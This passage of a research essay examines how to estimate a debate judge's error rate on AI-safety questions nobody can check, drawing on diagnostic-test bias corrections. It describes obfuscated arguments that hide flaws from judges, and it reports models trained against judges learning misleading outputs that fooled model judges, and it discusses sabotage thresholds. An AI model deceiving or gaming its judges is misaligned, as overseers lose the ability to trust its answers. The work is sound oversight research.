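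This is good evidence that obfuscated arguments are possible on questions with known answers, but weak evidence about how common they are. Skilled people built them deliberately while looking for the limits of debate, and they didn't report how often a debater who only wanted to win would have produced one. Barnes has also raised doubts about the evidence in a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a forum post announcing their protocol. Barnes says the recipe may well fail for arbitrary claims. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

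The rules of the physics debates matter too. In the structured version, the debate continued on only one disputed claim at a time, so an argument with one well-hidden flaw was hard to beat. Barnes and Christiano also found obfuscated arguments in free-form debates, but were less sure that they gave much extra help to the dishonest debater, who could already be vague or change the subject. Most later experiments with language models used free-form debates with a few short speeches. Researchers reported hardly any obfuscated arguments in them, but this may be due to the rules rather than the questions, since the 2020 physics debates and the later debates about stories differed in both.

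### Why the bias could run the other way

Verified questions can also be harder to judge than the questions people care about. In their mathematics experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton told the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A solution with a flawed step may still end in the right number, so a judge who has confirmed the flaw still has to work out the correct answer independently, which is much harder than checking one step. In a proof or a safety argument, the flaw alone might be enough for the judge to reject it. The resulting errors raise *b* on verified questions, so the measured rate would be too high for tasks where the judge assesses the reasoning itself.

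Obfuscation may also be more common in mathematics than in some fields without answer keys. A proof fails if any step fails, while a conclusion in medicine may rest on dozens of studies and still hold without several of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer the optimistic hope that all relevant problems might divide into those that depend precisely on each part, such as proofs, and those that don't, such as knowledge from noisy experiments. If so, *d* would be negative for someone who measures on proofs and uses debate on medical evidence. With the earlier numbers reversed, the measured error rate would be 16.4% and the target rate 8.8%.

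The choice of questions can have the same effect. Experimenters look for questions that the judge can't answer alone, but many questions in actual use may be routine.

None of these reasons makes it safe to assume that the measured rate is too high. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that, where no objective answer exists, a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. A field could therefore have fewer obfuscated arguments than mathematics and still have a higher error rate.

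### What theory says about which questions are safe

Theorists have precisely defined the contrast between proofs and piles of evidence. Suppose a claim depends on several subclaims, and each is wrong with probability at most *ε*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this breakdown into subclaims *ρ*-stable if the main claim then changes with probability at most *ρε*. A small *ρ* means the main claim can't be wrong unless many of its subclaims are wrong. The table shows three cases and, for each, the chance that checking one random subclaim reveals an error when the main claim is false.

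| Claim | Errors needed to make it false | Chance that one random check finds an error | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers support a conclusion, because 66 do | 17 of the 66 | At least 26% | About 4 |
| Most of 99 papers support it, because 50 do | 1 of the 50 | At least 2% | 50 |
| A proof is valid, because all 100 steps are | 1 of the 100 | At least 1% | 100 |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses this idea in its own protocol. The proposer splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can object that the argument is too sensitive (its *ρ* is above an agreed limit), and the proposer loses if the objection is correct. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim. The critic never needs to know which subclaim is false,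 so the proposer gains nothing by hiding the flaw from the critic.

After *k* levels of splitting, the critic is still only guaranteed to catch a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*k*. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is about one in a thousand, so the debate has to be repeated thousands of times to be reasonably sure of catching the claim. This is far less work than checking every bottom-level claim, since there would be about 9.5 billion of them if each claim had 99 parts. With *ρ* = 100, the guaranteed chance after five levels is only one in ten billion.

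*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better for a given breakdown if it treats human judgement as a black box that can be queried but not inspected. When every available breakdown of a question is sensitive, a more sophisticated protocol of this kind won't help much.

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which the opponent gives probabilities, covers the same class of problems. The definition of stability in its first version caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 limits changes in each subclaim's own probability instead of its probability given the other subclaims. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it introduces. According to the theory, instability causes false rejections, not false acceptances. This holds only when a debate uses this protocol and the debaters have learned to play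 it well. Most experiments that measured a judge's error rate used simpler rules, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The protocol also needs debaters of similar ability. In the forum discussion, a commenter asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Geoffrey Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and methods, and that a stronger prover could make arguments that its opponent can't defend against. Such arguments mislead the judge in the same way as obfuscated ones, though strictly speaking they aren't obfuscated, because one side knows the flaw.

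None of the conditions depends on whether the answer is known. A machine-checked proof with thousands of steps has a known answer and is about as sensitive as an argument can be. A claim that most studies support a drug may be very stable even if nobody has checked it. To judge whether a set of verified questions is a fair sample, an experimenter should therefore compare the arguments that verified and unverified questions require, as well as their subjects.

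### The dispute over stable arguments

How reassuring the theory is depends on how often real questions have stable arguments. In a 2025 post written before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving said that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They didn't claim that most questions have such evidence, and they asked whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence were independent.

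Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. Barnes thought obfuscation might still turn out to be rare in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because the honest side usually has a short, stable argument available. Unsupervised translation is a counterexample to the second possibility, because a model that has learned a language from raw text alone may translate a sentence correctly without having a short argument for its translation.

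Barnes also described another kind of protocol that would test whether the debaters could locate a flaw if there were one. In the factoring example, they could locate any flaw in the primality proof, but not in the claims about intervals. Such a protocol could accept some long and unstable arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case sketch, asked why the result wasn't a bigger step forward, given that obfuscation could now only prevent sound arguments from being accepted. Barnes answered that this had always been the problem. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the aim was to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. Barnes also didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. The two seem to agree on what the theorem shows and disagree mainly on how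 much it matters to lose the sound arguments.

Pfau offered a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on stability. He wrote that experience with current models gives strong reason to expect that they "will continue to generalise usably from verifiable domains to looser questions". On this view, debate's practical value depends on how few resources it needs to make that generalisation more reliable.

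If Pfau is right, models trained on mathematics and code will mostly give true answers to open-ended questions too. There would be fewer false answers to defend, and so fewer obfuscated arguments in total. But this concerns the proposer, and doesn't show that the judge is equally good at rejecting the false answers that remain. The view also rests on people's impressions of using models, and people often can't tell when a model is wrong on open-ended questions.

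### Judges on questions without an answer key

Tests suggest that model judges often err on open-ended questions even without obfuscation. In Baig and colleagues' benchmark, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near 50%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

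A model that disagrees with the researchers isn't always wrong, since they also disagree with one another. We can crudely correct for this by assuming that each pair has a right answer and that researchers err independently and equally often. Agreement of 77% then means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. If 13% of the recorded preferences are wrong, the correction from the previous section lowers the best model's error rate from 40% to about 36%. Researchers who share training and fashions probably don't err independently, so the true rate could be well outside the range of 36% to 40%.

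The models judged these proposals without a debate, and an opponent might have helped them. But even if debate halved the 36%, the ordinary error rate would still be 18%, more than double the 8% used for *b* in the example at the start of this section. The assumption that *b* is the same on both kinds of question may therefore matter more than the frequency of obfuscation.

Training against a judge makes the problem worse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the preferences of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the correct ones to train smaller judges, then trained other models against those judges. The models quickly learned to exploit judges that didn't reason before deciding. Those trained against reasoning judges went on to score well with gpt-oss-120b too, but they did so by learning to write misleading outputs, which also deceived other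 model judges on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark scored by language models. The training included no critic, so the result doesn't show how debate would have done.

Using a stronger judge in place of verified answers could undercount the errors that obfuscation causes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose this method for tasks without answers. Researchers would train small models and use the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. The suggestion is otherwise sensible, because the stronger judge would catch many mistakes that the smaller one misses. But if neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, the stronger judge may not find it either. Both judges would then reach the same wrong verdict, and the error would not be counted.

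### Measuring how common obfuscation is

No published study seems to have counted obfuscated arguments by type of question. In the 2025 discussion, Irving wrote that experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered "in various ways" to detect the problem, and that he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets to study it. The values of 2% and 20% used above are therefore illustrations, and even the sign of *d* is unknown.

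A useful comparison would keep the debaters, judge, rules and length limits the same and change only the questions. One group of questions would have known answers and short, decisive evidence. A second would have known answers that only a long argument can support. A third would be open at the time of the debate and settled later. The debaters would first need to be trained to win.

Pfau suggests asking whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. This type of question would fit the design well because the debaters can see the proof, the judge can't, and the answer is certain because it can be checked in the book. However, the dishonest debater can offer another correct proof, so the debaters end up arguing about which proof is more natural or clear, much as they would in a debate about research strategy. This would work only if the debaters couldn't quote the page.

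The experimenter also needs a test for obfuscation that doesn't rely on what the debaters say during the debate. For each false argument, specialists could take as long as they need to find the faulty step, or the experimenter could plant one. Each debater would then say privately whether the conclusion is true and how likely each step is to be wrong. If both know that a 100-step argument is false but give the faulty step about a 1% chance of being wrong, no more than any other step, the argument is obfuscated. If the dishonest debater gives the faulty step a 90% chance, it is hiding a flaw it knows about, and a better critic might find it.

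Smaller differences take more debates to detect. About 50 false arguments in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 2% and 5% would take nearly 600 in each group, and specialists might spend hours on each argument.

If obfuscation turned out to be rare where evidence is short and common where arguments are long, argument length would be the main cause, and experimenters could choose verified questions whose arguments are as long as those they expect in practice. Matching the length wouldn't be enough if obfuscation were also much more common on open questions than on verified questions with equally long arguments.

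## Adjusting the estimate for questions nobody can check

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how accurate a diagnostic test is. To find out whether the test was right about a patient, they need a more reliable examination, such as a biopsy. Biopsies are expensive and sometimes risky, so many patients never have one, and those who do aren't typical. Researchers have studied the resulting errors in accuracy estimates since the 1970s. Their methods apply to debate if we treat the judge's verdict as the test result and the answer key as the biopsy.

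### Verification bias and spectrum bias

Verification bias occurs when a test's result affects who gets a more reliable examination, and researchers count only the people who got it. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. The test detects 80 of the 100 and clears 810 of the 900 healthy people. Doctors then examine everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative. They find 82 people with the disease, 80 of whom the test had detected. The test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, appears to be 98% when it is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, appears to be 47% instead of 90%, because the doctors never examine most of the people it cleared.

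Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. In Alonzo's example, the doctors examined 83 of the 830 people who tested negative and found the disease in two. If those 83 are typical, about 20 of the 830 have the disease, and the sensitivity is 80 out of 100. The correction works only if, among people with the same test result, the doctors' choice of whom to examine is unrelated to who is ill.

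Alonzo also describes a real study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. All had an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress, but only 78 had an angiogram to check for narrowed arteries. Patients with a positive scan were nine times as likely to get an angiogram. The scan's sensitivity was 74% among those 78 patients and 24% after the correction. The corrected figure may well be too low. Of the 28 patients who had an angiogram despite a negative scan, 15 had the disease, so the correction counts more than half of all 407 patients with negative scans as having it. But doctors probably chose those 28 because they had other signs of illness.

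Researchers often miss this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Spectrum bias comes from testing too narrow a range of patients. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many tests that first seemed promising proved worthless. They found that a test can look better than it is if the ill and healthy people in the study don't vary enough, or if the people who make the true diagnosis know the test result. They thought avoiding these two mistakes might have prevented the early enthusiasm for carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer.

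*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In the general population, where more people are borderline cases, sensitivity falls to 72% and specificity to 92%. If a tenth of a doctor's patients are infected, a positive result would be right 78% of the time under the first pair of figures and 50% under the second.

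Most debate experiments resemble the hospital study. The experimenter chooses the questions before seeing any verdicts, so the verdicts can't affect which answers get checked, but the questions may be unusually clear-cut. Verification bias becomes a problem once people start using debate. They act on the answers the judge accepts and sometimes discover that one was wrong, but they discard the answers the judge rejects, so they rarely learn that one was right.

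Checking a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers would solve this, but checking only the suspicious ones would not. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, if doctors choose whom to examine based on anything besides the test result, even the estimated share of positive results that are correct becomes unreliable.

### Reweighting the groups

If the experimenter can record how verified questions differ from unverified ones, reweighting can correct for those differences. The experimenter sorts the debates into groups, measures each group's error rate on verified questions, and averages the rates, weighting each by its group's share of the unverified questions.

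Suppose an organisation has held 1,000 debates and can verify the answers in 300. The judge was wrong in 30 of those, or 10%. The other 700 are more often about experiment design and more often involve long arguments.

| Topic | Argument | Judge | Verified debates | Wrong verdicts | Unverified debates | Expected wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Short | Confident | 120 | 3 (2.5%) | 40 | 1 |
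| Code | Short | Unsure | 50 | 6 (12%) | 50 | 6 |
| Code | Long | Confident | 40 | 4 (10%) | 60 | 6 |
| Code | Long | Unsure | 30 | 6 (20%) | 50 | 10 |
| Experiment design | Short | Confident | 20 | 1 (5%) | 100 | 5 |
| Experiment design | Short | Unsure | 15 | 3 (20%) | 100 | 20 |
| Experiment design | Long | Confident | 15 | 3 (20%) | 200 | 40 |
| Experiment design | Long | Unsure | 10 | 4 (40%) | 100 | 40 |

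The last column adds up to 128, so the reweighted error rate on unverified questions is 128/700, or 18.3%. The estimated error rate for all 1,000 debates is 15.8%.

Confidence is worth including because Carro and colleagues found that people's verdicts after a debate were more reliable when given with high confidence. They also recorded what judges believed about the subject beforehand. If the people who will judge the real questions have different beliefs from the people in the experiment, prior belief should also be a grouping factor.

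But each extra factor makes the groups smaller. In the table, 80 of the 128 expected errors come from the last two rows, which contain only 25 verified debates. The judge was wrong in three of the 15 debates in the second-last row. If it had been wrong in five, the reweighted rate would be 22%, and if it had been wrong in one, the rate would be 14%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*, a medical simulation study, reports the same problem. Verifying another 100 long debates about experiment design would improve the estimate more than verifying another 1,000 short ones about code.

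Reweighting also assumes that within each group, verdicts are wrong equally often on questions whose answers can be verified and questions whose answers can't. This seems reasonable for many kinds of error. For example, an inattentive judge will probably overlook a decisive line in a long argument about as often whether or not an answer key exists.

This assumption is much less plausible for obfuscated arguments. They end up in the same group as honest arguments of the same length on the same topic, because a judge may be equally confident about both. Within a group, answers are also easier to verify when flaws in the arguments are easier to find. Suppose none of the 15 verified debates in the second-last row contained an obfuscated argument, but 30% of the 200 unverified ones do, and the judge is wrong in half of those. The expected number of errors in that row would then be 58 instead of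 40, but the experimenter's records would look the same.

Alonzo describes a 1993 method for cases like this. It requires knowing how much more likely doctors are to examine an ill patient than a healthy one with the same test result. For debate, the equivalent ratio is *λ*, the chance that someone verifies the answer when the verdict is wrong divided by the chance when it is right. The true odds of error in a group are the measured odds divided by *λ*. In the second-last row, the measured odds are 3 to 12. If *λ* is one half, the true odds are 6 to 12, so a third of the verdicts in that group are wrong.

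Applying the same *λ* to every row raises the error rate for all 1,000 debates from 15.8% to about 26%. As Alonzo says of the medical version, these ratios are usually unknown and may be hard to estimate. Still, an experimenter can calculate the error rate for several values of *λ* and report how quickly it rises.

### What holds without assumptions

The experimenter can also find a range for the overall error rate without assuming anything about the unverified debates. The judge made 30 known errors in the 300 verified debates. The overall error rate is therefore 3% (30/1,000) if all 700 unverified verdicts were right, and 73% (730/1,000) if they were all wrong. In general, if a share *v* of the debates is verified and the judge is wrong in a share *e* of those, the overall error rate lies between *ve* and *ve* + 1 − *v*.

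In medicine, Kosinski and Barnhart proposed bounds of this kind in 2003. Their formula puts the scan's sensitivity in the chest-pain study between 10% and 83%.

The width of the range equals the share of debates that nobody has verified. If the organisation ran more debates and again verified 30% of them, the range would still be 70 points wide. If the error rate on verified questions is 10%, the organisation would have to verify about 94% of the answers to show in this way that the overall error rate is below 15%, and it would then have little need for debate. For the unverified questions alone, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

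If we assume that the judge does no worse than a coin flip on unverified questions with two possible answers, the upper limit on the overall error rate falls from 73% to 38%. This assumption may be wrong, because a judge who trusts skilful false arguments can do worse than chance.

These bounds are too wide for most decisions. They are mainly useful for checking narrower estimates. If 70% of the questions are unverified and someone reports an error rate of 16%, give or take 3 points, nearly all of that precision comes from assumptions.

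### How much obfuscation would be too much

Nobody knows how common obfuscated arguments are, so it may be more useful to ask how common they would have to be to change the decision. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis.

Suppose an organisation can tolerate wrong verdicts in 15% of debates. As in the earlier illustration, the judge is wrong in 8% of ordinary debates and 50% of obfuscated ones. If a share *q* of debates is obfuscated, the error rate is 8% + 42% × *q*. It reaches 15% when *q* is 7/42, or about 17%. More generally, if *T* is the tolerated rate, *a* the error rate in obfuscated debates and *b* the rate in the others, the tipping point is

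(*T* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

The table shows how the tipping point for a 15% tolerance depends on the two error rates.

| Error rate in ordinary debates | Judge wrong in 25% of obfuscated debates | Judge wrong in 50% | Judge wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 22% | 12% |
| 8% | 41% | 17% | 9% |
| 12% | 23% | 8% | 4% |

The tipping point depends heavily on the error rate in ordinary debates. If that rate rises from 8% to 12%, a difference well within the margin of error of many published experiments, the tipping point falls by half. If it is above 15%, it exceeds the tolerance even without obfuscation, and ordinary debates about research plans could easily be hard enough to push it that high.

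Showing that obfuscation is below the 17% tipping point takes far fewer debates than measuring it precisely. If specialists examined 17 randomly chosen debates and found no obfuscated arguments, they could be 95% confident that the share was below 17%. This would be difficult because they would have to recognise obfuscated arguments on questions nobody can check. They could instead use questions that took years to settle, but then someone would have to argue that those are similar enough to the questions nobody can check.

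An estimate biased in debate's favour can still show that debate is too unreliable to use. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, discuss a study of X-rays for finding faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The surgeons had used the X-rays in making the final diagnosis, which should have made the X-rays look more accurate than they were. The X-rays still missed too many faults, so Kohn and colleagues conclude that a normal X-ray can't rule out a fault. Similarly, if a judge is wrong in 25% of debates on verified questions, and the unverified questions are at least as hard, no adjustment is needed to show that the error rate exceeds a 15% tolerance. The assumption that unverified questions are at least as hard must be justified separately, since some verified questions are harder to judge than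 the questions people care about.

### Debating first and verifying later

Experimenters can also run debates on questions that are still open, store the verdicts, and score them once the answers are known, much as they could with unproved mathematical statements. This lets them test debate on questions that nobody could have put in a benchmark.

Debating before the answer is known is also a stronger safeguard against memorisation than filtering old questions. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict benchmark scores from descriptions of experiments. Using papers published after the models' training data ended reduced the risk of leaks but didn't eliminate it, partly because one of the models could search the web. So the researchers also collected 79 results from 52 newly released papers and had the models predict them before search engines had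 indexed the papers.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of questions that would suit delayed verification of debates. It contains 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from mathematics to mythology. Each had gone unanswered for at least two years. Models propose answers, other models screen them, and experts check those that pass. The best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and experts have confirmed that some of those answers are correct.

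The collection also shows which questions delayed verification leaves out. Nie and colleagues began with about 3 million unanswered questions and kept 0.02%. Among other things, models had to agree that a question was clear and solvable in principle, and that it had an objective, verifiable answer. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes many of the questions for which people want debate, such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

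Some questions about research can be settled, but doing so takes a lot of work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a prediction system on 35 unpublished ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Expert researchers then carried out the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted whether the new method would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Even after more than 3,600 hours of expert work, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy was roughly 45% to 80%, which includes chance. The experiment involved no debate, but a debate experiment on the same kind of question would take about as much work.

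Another problem is that a verdict can be counted as verified just because nothing went wrong afterward. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Of the 55 who had an angiogram, five had a clot. The doctors only monitored the other 76, none of whom developed symptoms. If all 76 are counted as free of clots, the scans were right 96% of the time. The researchers called this an upper limit, because some of the 76 might have had clots that an angiogram would have found. Similarly, if a judge accepts a research plan and the project goes reasonably well, that doesn't prove the plan was better than the rejected one, which nobody tried.

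People are also more likely to try the plans that the judge accepted, which brings back verification bias. To prevent this, the experimenter can choose at random, before the debates, which questions to follow up, and then follow them up whatever the verdict.

Even with these gaps, delayed verification is the best available test of reweighting. The experimenter can use questions with known answers to predict the error rate for each group of open questions, then compare the prediction with the actual rate as answers arrive. Nie and colleagues prepared a set of 30 questions that would help, chosen by the same criteria but with accepted answers. If the judge makes many more errors on the late-settled questions than reweighting predicted, the grouping leaves out something important. Plotting the error rate against the time each question took to settle would also be useful. If the rate rises steadily,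 it is probably higher still for questions that never get settled.

### What a safety case needs

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues shows where such an estimate would be used. Their argument that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe for a particular job depends on four claims. First, training must have brought the debaters close to their best possible play. Second, debaters who play that well must be wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. Third, that fraction must stay small while the company uses the agent, which Buhl and colleagues hope to ensure by continuing to train it. Fourth, that many errors must be too few to cause serious harm.

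The judge's error rate mainly supports part of the second claim. Because nobody can check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. This process would take far too many resources to run, so they want a mathematical proof that debate gives nearly the same answers. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat here, since judges would see through them in the full process but might not in a single debate. Buhl and colleagues also need evidence that the imaginary process gives true answers, which requires people to be good at judging the claims they would see in it. They suggest using trial debates to support this.

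This requirement is narrower than a low error rate over whole debates. It is meant for prover-estimator debate, where a simulated human judges only the last subclaim, so the relevant error rate is for the kind of small claims that come up at the end of such debates. Most published experiments instead measure verdicts on a whole question after a few speeches.

Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors, because they expect random ones to average out during training. A 10% error rate could mean that every question has a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, or that the judge always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong. The second case would teach the agent false answers. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to repeat debates on the same question, preferably with different judges.

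Besides the worry that evidence from mathematics may not carry over, they list several objections they can't yet answer. In fields where answers can't be verified, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. Since a model would simulate the human judge, someone also has to show that it does so faithfully.

For the last claim, they assume that every error is as harmful as possible and ask how many errors it would take to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If 1% of actions are bad, the expected number is 10, which leaves some margin. If the true rate is 3%, the expected number is 30, which leaves none. So the argument could fail if the estimate from verified questions is too low by a factor of three, which is easy to imagine given the illustrations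 above.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument isn't strong with current techniques. Elasky and colleagues say their experiments test only a narrower precondition for the safety case, namely whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal where answers can be verified.

### What to disclose with an error rate

Medical researchers have a checklist, called STARD, for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. Usher-Smith and colleagues emphasise its advice to describe how severe the patients' illnesses were and how accuracy varied between subgroups. Debate has no such checklist. A reader who wants to use a published error rate for other questions would need at least the following:

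- The unverified questions that the figure is meant to inform, and how they differ from the verified ones in topic and length of argument.
- Where the verified questions came from, how their answers are known, what share of the recorded answers is probably wrong, and how many questions the researchers removed and why.
- The debaters, the judge, their prompts and the rules, including who chose the answers, whether the critic could agree, and any word limits.
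- Whether the debaters had been trained to win, which checkpoint the figure describes, and whether the researchers chose it before looking at the answer key.
- How many right and wrong answers the judge accepted and rejected, for each group as well as in total.
- The same counts for the judge alone and for consultancy, with the form of consultancy.
- The number of different questions and judges, and a margin of error that allows for repeated verdicts on the same question.
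- How many verdicts were missing, unreadable or abstentions. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two small studies that may have left out unclear scans found that it detected every clot. A third, which made the operator decide even in unclear cases, found that it detected 70%.
- Any search for obfuscated arguments, with the number of false arguments examined, the time that specialists spent on each, and how many flaws they failed to find.
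- The reweighted rate, the bounds that hold without assumptions, and the share of obfuscated debates at which the error rate would exceed the stated tolerance.
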